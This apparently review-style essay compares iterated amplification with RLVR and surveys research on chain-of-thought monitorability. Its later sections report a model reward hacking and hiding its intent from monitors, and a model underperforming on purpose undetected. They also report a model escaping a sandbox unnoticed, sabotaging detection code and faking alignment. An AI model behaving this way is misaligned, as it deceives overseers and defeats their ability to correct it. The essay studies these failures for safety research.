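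Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of this kind. On the 74 pairs that came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent. Thinking longer also helped Fable 5, which scored only 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting, but did not reliably help the other models.

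The researchers' own judgements were an unreliable standard too. They agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions, and 49 per cent afterwards across all levels of confidence. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements they felt strongly confident about after discussion, and 77 per cent after the further selection. The human figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues traced 17 per cent of the disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal, 23 per cent to different expectations about what would work, and 21 per cent to different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility matter.

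These disagreements would also matter for iterated amplification, because if two careful researchers weigh novelty and feasibility differently, the choice of H determines how X learns to weigh them. The researchers in this study also had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussions. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

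Models do much better at research when experiments produce a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and a separate coding agent to run the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measured. The best methods greatly reduced these problems. The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) recommends delegating this kind of task to AI, but notes that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

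*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later publications as the standard instead of asking for opinions. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models found similar broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. But publications record what researchers chose to work on, so a better idea that nobody pursued would count against a model.

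### The closest methods to the original

Iterated amplification needed a training signal that worked without a known answer, was based on a person's standards, and came from a judge with some advantage over the model being trained.

| Training signal | What sets the standard | What judges a new answer | The judge's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, as proposed | H's way of splitting and combining | H, or H' imitating H | Help from several copies of X |
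| Answer key or unit tests | The key or the tests | A program, sometimes a model | Knowing the answer or the rules |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer | The model | Several attempts |
| Written principles | The people who wrote them | A model | The text to refer to |
| Rubric | The person or model that wrote it | A model | Specific criteria |
| Trained grader | The scores or answers it learned from | A model | Often more time to reason |

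A majority vote needs no answer key, so it passes the external-objective test, which RLVR fails. It is still a poor successor to iterated amplification because it has no place for a person's judgement. The test distinguishes iterated amplification from expert iteration, but passing it does not mean that a method preserves what Christiano wanted from H.

Rubrics written by people come closest to iterated amplification in structure, because a person divides the question of quality into parts and decides how much each part counts. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment come closest in purpose, because people wrote down how a model should behave in cases that no answer key covers. In all three, however, a person states the standard in advance and a model applies it, whereas in iterated amplification H would have kept making decisions throughout training, with better help each time.

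The learned-reward version of iterated amplification could make human judgement part of the training signal again, because the reward model would learn from the judgements of a person helped by copies of the current model. Baig and colleagues tested researchers and models separately, so TASTE does not show whether a researcher working with several copies of Fable 5 would score above 77 per cent at judging proposals or be misled by the copies.

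## Does the loop keep raising ability, or does it stall?

Iterated amplification rests on a prediction about many rounds of training. If amplification always beats the current model, and distillation keeps most of the gain, repeating the two steps should take a model far beyond where it started. Write aₙ for the model's ability after n rounds, g(aₙ) for what amplification adds to it, and d for the share of that gain that distillation keeps. Then

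aₙ₊₁ = aₙ + d·g(aₙ)

If amplification adds 10 points in every round (g) and distillation keeps 80 per cent of them (d), the model gains 8 points a round for as long as the loop runs. The gains stop if the amplified system does no better than the model alone (g = 0) or if the model cannot learn what the amplified system does (d = 0). Search was still making AlphaGo Zero much stronger when its training ended, so g had not reached zero.

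The loop can also stall even if every round brings a gain. Suppose amplification always closes half the distance to a fixed ceiling of 100. With d at 0.8, a model that starts at 40 rises to 64, 78 and then 87 over three rounds, but it never passes 100. It could do so only if the ceiling rose as the model improved.

In RLVR the amplified system is a model that makes many attempts, plus a checker that picks out the right ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

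pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 256 attempts will include a right answer 99.4 per cent of the time, so training has something to reinforce. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help. RLVR trains the model to succeed on the first attempt (pass@1). But whether the loop can continue depends on the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds (pass@k at large k), because that is the target for the next round.

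### Does RLVR add ability or reliability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. On mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They also tested models of 7 and 14 billion on programming, and one of 7 billion on visual problems. For each problem they generated n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

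pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This gives the chance that k answers picked at random include a correct one.

The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up and overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. More training widened the gap. In one run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others, with these scores in per cent:

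| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the share the model solved in one attempt (pass@1) nearly tripled, while the share it solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by five points. The model was getting better at solving in one attempt what it could already solve in many.

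Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school maths problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all of which were among the 23 that its base model solved. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model whether they had few or many attempts at each problem.

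Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which had no such limit. In language, RLVR relies on the base model to produce sensible answers, because attempts that differ greatly from the base model's answers are usually nonsense and receive no reward.

### What a falling pass@k can hide

Pass@k at a large k is a generous standard for the base model. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, which makes it useless in practice. Training a model to do the task reliably is a real improvement, even though the base model would also pass at a large enough k. Trained models also give less varied answers, which can lower their score at large k even if their reasoning has not got worse.

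Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, traced much of the decline to training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8, so its pass@256 is practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it makes the answers less varied. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 rounds on the same set of problems. After the fifth round, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable.

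When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their full method gives more weight to problems that can still raise pass@k. It increased pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks the increase was at most 0.4 points, so there the method mainly kept pass@256 from falling.

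Problems that the model always fails are harder to use, because they give GRPO no signal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without exploration from outside, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training with a teacher. In each round they selected 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, trained the model on the teacher's solutions, and then went back to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. About 60 solutions from outside the loop were enough to produce this gain.

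### New methods built from old steps

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to apply replacement rules to strings of letters, such as ae → c and bc → a. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. They limited each answer to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

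Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules, for instance by replacing bae with a in a single step. This is close to what Christiano meant by distillation, since the model learned to do in one step what had taken several, and the tokens it saved let it solve harder problems. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

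Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the small model to imitate its own successful answers, much as STaR does. The copy improved faster at first and then levelled off. A successful answer can contain invalid steps, and imitation copies these along with the useful ones. GRPO, by contrast, discourages steps that are more common in failed answers. The 2018 algorithm avoided this problem because it copied only final answers.

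Results on ordinary benchmarks vary with the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion. After training, pass@1024 usually fell in mathematics. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the Qwen model's pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. They also sorted answers to 240 questions by method. The trained Qwen model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a method absent from 16 of the base model's answers. Because 16 answers is a small sample, some of those methods may be rare in the base model rather than absent.

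Short training seems mostly to improve reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a longer run called ProRL also went beyond its starting model on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but levelled off on others. But ProRL's starting model had already learned from R1's outputs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from abilities the model already had.

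The starting model's training also matters. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60 per cent during reinforcement learning, and those that had learned only backward reasoning levelled off at about 50 per cent. A model that had learned both did better because it could learn which one suited each problem.

The models in all these comparisons are small, and larger ones might give different results. *LUMOS* (2026) offers some evidence that they would not. RLVR's advantage over supervised training narrowed between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and at the larger size it looked more like efficient sampling. However, the RLVR-trained model already scored 74 per cent on the main maths test at 7 billion parameters and 88 per cent at 32 billion, which left less room for improvement.

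Much larger models do keep improving in practice. Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with about a trillion parameters from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. The result is an average over three runs, with no comparison of the models over many attempts per problem, so it doesn't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems given hundreds of tries.

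### What more training costs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that progress in a single long run follows an S-shaped curve. The average success rate R after spending an amount of computation C is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely.

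The ceiling applies to one model, method and set of problems. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a higher one. In a study of very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with better pretraining had higher ceilings. When a run stalls, the loop may therefore still be able to raise ability with a better method or starting model.

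In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated how much computation each gain requires by comparing two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation per question raised its AIME score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase in computation to match a 100-fold increase in computation per question. These figures are estimates because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axes. Ord found a similar ratio for OpenAI's next model, o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. To match o3, o1 would have needed to write about three times as many tokens.

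Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile while it was a small part of training, because even a large increase added little to the total computation. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it took 3.75 per cent as much computation as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If the figure is 1 per cent, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the computation used for pretraining. Once the two use equal amounts, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, and concluded that the gains available for little extra computation were nearly over.

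Ord also found that most of the improvement from the first base models to reasoning models came from longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example. In the recurrence, only the smaller improvement at a fixed length counts as a gain that distillation has kept, because the rest requires the model to reason at length again for every question.

In July 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported large further gains from giving more reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7, a model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-1.7*). The new model scored 42.3 per cent on the company's own FrontierCode test, against 30.1 for Kimi K2.7 Code, and 81.5 against 72.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Pan and colleagues say this challenges the idea of a "post-training ceiling".

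Pan and colleagues also identify one avoidable cause of stalling, which is that a strong model may stop varying its attempts, so the reward levels off within a few hundred steps. In the recurrence, g falls to zero because the checker has no different attempts to choose between. They reduced this problem by keeping the model from sampling very unlikely tokens, and the model kept improving well past the point where earlier runs had stalled. But they also built a pipeline to select better training problems, so their result shows that Kimi K2.7 had room to improve, not that more rounds on the same problems would have been enough.

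Ord had predicted that gains would become expensive, not that they would stop, and Cognition's scores alone don't show how much its gains cost. Xiaomi reported that the reinforcement learning for its largest model cost $2.6 million, a modest sum for a gain of 14 points on DeepSWE. Ord's estimates describe OpenAI's methods up to 2025, and better methods can change both how fast ability rises with more training and where it levels off.

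### Why not amplify by reasoning alone?

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked what the turn to RLVR implies for iterated amplification. His impression was that language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written, do not reason well enough for iterated amplification to take them to arbitrary levels of ability, so companies rely mainly on RLVR. He asked whether this was wrong and suggested three possible explanations if it was right. Language models might have a flaw in their design or training. Human reasoning might be too weak, in which case HCH, the imaginary tree of people consulting copies of themselves, was never going to work. Or reasoning itself might have a limit, so that no reasoner could reach arbitrary levels of ability just by repeating the process.

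One reply accepted that language models have a flaw, which it considered fixable, but argued that the main limit on HCH is that reasoning cannot make up for missing evidence. A tree of experts could think about two transport plans for a million years without learning how many people would take the bus. Observing the world is also often much easier than working out the answer. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until even perfect reasoning cannot produce a reliable forecast.

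This explains why a model might need experiments or test results, but not why developers use answer keys in mathematics. A maths problem already contains all the information needed to solve it, so the key only replaces checking that the model cannot yet do reliably. Dai's first explanation fits mathematics better.

Another part of the reply was that RLVR already does some of what iterated amplification was meant to do, because a model works out an answer slowly and then learns to reach it faster. Someone else agreed but pointed out that the model must first have a good sense of which lines of thought are worth pursuing. Checkable examples in mathematics and programming can teach this up to roughly human level and somewhat beyond, but perhaps not much further. The pass@k results are consistent with this, since a model cannot learn from correct solutions it never produces.

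Dai's explanation of why companies chose RLVR is harder to support. They may have chosen it because it was cheap and worked, whether or not reasoning alone would also have worked. DeepSeek's failed attempt at repeated tree search is some evidence for his view, but in that attempt no person decided how to split the problems.

### Would a stall count against Christiano's proposal?

If RLVR stalls because the model never produces a right answer to some problems, the cause is the use of repeated sampling as amplification, and splitting up those problems might still work. In the earlier example of a task with 20 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, so sampling the whole task takes about a million attempts. If H, the human overseer, can separate the steps and recognise a right answer to each, about 40 attempts at single steps are enough, an average of two per step. The model could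 then train on the complete solution. But if H cannot recognise right answers, the model still gets each step right only half the time, and splitting the task doesn't help.

Dai's second explanation casts doubt on whether people have that skill on hard problems, and the RLVR experiments do not test this. If RLVR keeps improving models for many more rounds, that will show that they can learn repeatedly from their own amplified output when a checker removes the mistakes, but not that they can do so for a transport plan, where H's judgement has to replace the checker.

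Neither continued gains nor a stall would show whether a safe model stays safe from one round to the next. Ability still matters to whether developers would adopt iterated amplification, because Christiano expected them to reject a safe method that was much slower than its rivals. Every improvement in RLVR raises the standard that iterated amplification would have to meet.

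## Which of the safety properties came along with the method?

Christiano's induction needed four things that the amplify-and-distil loop does not provide by itself. The overseer had to be able to see how a model reached its answer, and the training signal had to reward what the overseer wanted. Each new model had to keep the good intentions of the system it learned from, and it had to stay harmless in situations unlike its training. Researchers have since tested all four in language models, usually without iterated amplification in mind.

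### Reading a model's reasoning

The 2018 algorithm had readable steps only during training, because the finished X answered directly. A reasoning model writes out its steps every time somebody uses it, so an overseer has more to inspect than under the 2018 proposal.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, caught OpenAI's o3-mini reward hacking on programming tasks by having another model read its chain of thought. This could work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs, and GPT-4o, a weaker model, could also do the monitoring. Christiano had expected to need an overseer smarter than the model in training, but an overseer has much less to work out when the model writes down its plan to cheat.

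OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *An Alien Mind* that the chain of thought tends to be honest because RLVR grades only the outcome, not the chain of thought, so training gives a model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. This applies only to what the model needs to write down, so a bad tendency that requires no written reasoning may never show up there.

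Developers lose this benefit if they start grading the chain of thought. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that looked innocent to the monitor, the model could learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. OpenAI therefore tries not to supervise the chain of thought, and it hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users partly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer's view of how a model reached its answer was supposed to shape the training signal. Current practice instead keeps most of what the overseer reads out of the training signal so that it stays informative.

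The rule is easy to break by accident, as OpenAI did when it graded some chains of thought during reinforcement learning. The company investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

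UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a score. A model does a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. The question might be whether a planted hint changed the first model's answer, which theorem it used, or whether it cheated. The score is

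g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. By this measure monitors did better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly so.

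That was good news for safety, and partly a surprise. Christiano had treated informed oversight as an unsolved problem on which his whole plan depended, and companies got a workable version of it from a method they adopted to improve test scores. But in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing laboratories already called the opportunity "fragile".

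### Reasoning that is not written down

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model does not write down. Researchers measure this unwritten reasoning by asking the model to answer immediately, then finding how long a person would need for tasks the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used this method on 43 benchmarks. It estimated a time of roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that the figure had doubled about once a year since 2019.

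OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke with that trend. The UK institute tested it before release on competition mathematics and reported a horizon of 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken more than three years. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the number. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately tested a broader set of tasks and put the horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

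Astra also had more control over what it did write. The comparison below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes the UK institute's results.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solved without written reasoning, in minutes of human work | 3.6 | 30.9 |
| Instructions about the form of its reasoning that the model followed, UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
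| The same in OpenAI's test, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate underperformance that a monitor of the reasoning caught, when the model was told to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The third row measures whether a model can control the form of its reasoning when told to, for instance by reasoning entirely in lower-case letters. A model that can do this might also be able to shape its reasoning to suit a monitor. For this reason, OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that the low scores of the models it tested were good news.

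In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues trace the two abilities to different stages of training. Unwritten reasoning improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, measured as lower perplexity, and some architecture changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect that together they will make models harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all frontier laboratories to publish their own figures.

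Two of these causes are part of the amplify-and-distil loop as developers now run it, with reinforcement learning followed by training on model-written text. If Wang and colleagues are right, the loop itself can weaken the oversight that reasoning models brought. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI had earlier found that control over the reasoning fell with more training of this kind.

Christiano's distillation was also meant to produce better unwritten reasoning. But iterated amplification kept a readable process in the amplification step, where H and the copies of X would still visibly split up each new question. A reasoning model that stops writing out its reasoning has no comparable process for people to read.

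### Recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of it with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) explains how this differs from other models. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers, and a reasoning model writes down the intermediate result and reads it back before continuing. A looped model sends the output of some layers through the same layers again before writing anything. It can therefore do more reasoning per written word, and studies have found the same performance with 50 to 90 per cent less computation.

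Pachocki replied publicly that OpenAI had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning would remain legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also reports that OpenAI was confident the architecture had not caused the drop. This is compatible with what Wang and colleagues found in November. An architecture can improve unwritten reasoning in general without causing the decline in Astra, if Astra uses little of it, though outsiders cannot check how much it uses.

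Many of the critics Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. The saving in computation gives them a reason to. Christiano had expected competition to eliminate safe methods with a high overhead, and if a looped model can do the same work with half the computation, written reasoning now looks like one of those methods.

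Losing the text might matter less if overseers could look inside the network. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason in internal states, testing whether a monitor could tell that a model had relied on a planted hint. The monitor's success depended more on the kind of task and on its access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words. Pachocki hopes to combine reading the reasoning with monitors trained on the network's internal activity, which would be closer to the informed oversight that Christiano had in mind.

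### What monitors still catch

Most of the decline in Astra's monitorability comes from how little it writes. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra reasoned at greater length, its monitorability score mostly recovered to the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, though a gap remained in two of the test settings.

OpenAI also gave Astra difficult mathematics problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor that could see everything caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to misconduct that needs little thought. But that limit rises whenever a model learns to do more without writing, and 30-minute mathematics problems used to require written reasoning.

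Actions are a second source of evidence. Monitors that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all sabotage attempts in one set of tests and all of them in another. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. OpenAI's regular monitoring system was also poor at noticing deliberate underperformance, which may involve no forbidden action.

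In December 2026 the UK institute published results for several models. Its researchers had expected some decline, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for a test in which models were told to leave a simulated sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the real attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models.

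The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos refused to try. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

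Deliberate training may be able to reverse the loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra training stage that makes a model's reasoning more informative about its output. This stage uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to work around. The method substantially restored monitorability in models where other training had damaged it, and it improved predictions of safety-relevant behaviour in undamaged models on three benchmarks. This is the most direct answer so far to the worry that overseers must choose between reading the reasoning and training on it, although a method that works on test models may not be enough to counter the pressures in a frontier training run.

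### Rewarding the intended behaviour

The second property concerns the training signal. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking can do damage well beyond the task with the flawed check. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training.

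The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave when no programming score was at stake, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

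This is a bad result for Christiano's induction because one faulty training signal damaged a model's general intentions in a single round. But when the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated almost every time. Plausibly, a model that cheats to score well learns to be a rule-breaker only if the cheating is against the rules. The researchers also supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment measures how far cheating spreads once it starts, not how often it would start unaided.

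A model can also learn to seek the grader's approval without visibly cheating. Ordinary tests can't detect this because the grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a model trying to satisfy either one behaves the same way. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to side with the grader.

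*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

Varying the training environments weakens narrow tricks but not the habit of working out what the grader wants. Suppose a run has 1,000 training steps, spread evenly across its environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced 100 times. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced only once. Working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 1,000 steps either way. So can trying to help the user, provided the checks reward real help. Variety therefore leaves these two general strategies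 in competition, and they lead to different behaviour wherever a check is wrong. This is awkward for developers, who often add variety to make good behaviour carry over to new situations.

Christiano has concluded from this kind of evidence that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as he put it at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The 2018 paper had given much the same reason for wanting a better training signal than a proxy. His estimate is a judgement about where the trend leads, and Højmark and colleagues' experiment supports his premise about training more than the three-year timeframe. They tested versions without safety training, so their result does not show how much of the tendency remains in released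 models.

Iterated amplification would have only partly avoided this problem, because Christiano's preferred version also trained X to win approval. It relied on a better judge for protection, and nobody has shown that current model graders remain more capable than the models they train, as he intended the judge to be.

### What a student inherits

For the induction to work, distillation has to pass on the teacher's good intentions along with its answers. Distillation can also pass on traits that the training text doesn't mention. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before this training.

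Harmful traits spread in the same way. Students became misaligned after learning from a misaligned teacher's chains of thought on school mathematics, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned.

The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, and generally disappeared when they did not. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain this. A simplified version takes a teacher whose parameters have moved by a small amount Δ_T from the shared starting point. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·Δ_T, and one small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by

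Δ_S = η·Jᵀ·J·Δ_T

where η is the step size. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η·‖J·Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The proof covers only small steps, but the owl experiment suggests that the tendency extends further.

STaR and DeepSeek-R1 both meet the condition, because each went back to its original base model for training. Keeping only correct answers would therefore not stop a bad trait from getting through. DeepSeek also trained small Qwen and Llama models on the same samples. Their different starting points should have protected them from this effect, but they could still imitate what the text openly shows.

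The mechanism should transmit good traits equally well, which is the favourable reading for Christiano. If H and the copies of X are trustworthy, a student with the same starting point would tend to pick up their trustworthiness, even from answers about transport plans. But the student would also pick up any hidden fault, and people inspecting the training text would not find it.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens over many rounds. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or a mystical tone they called "bliss". Each model then wrote text to train the next, and GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth round or later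 exceeded the first model's by at least 15 points.

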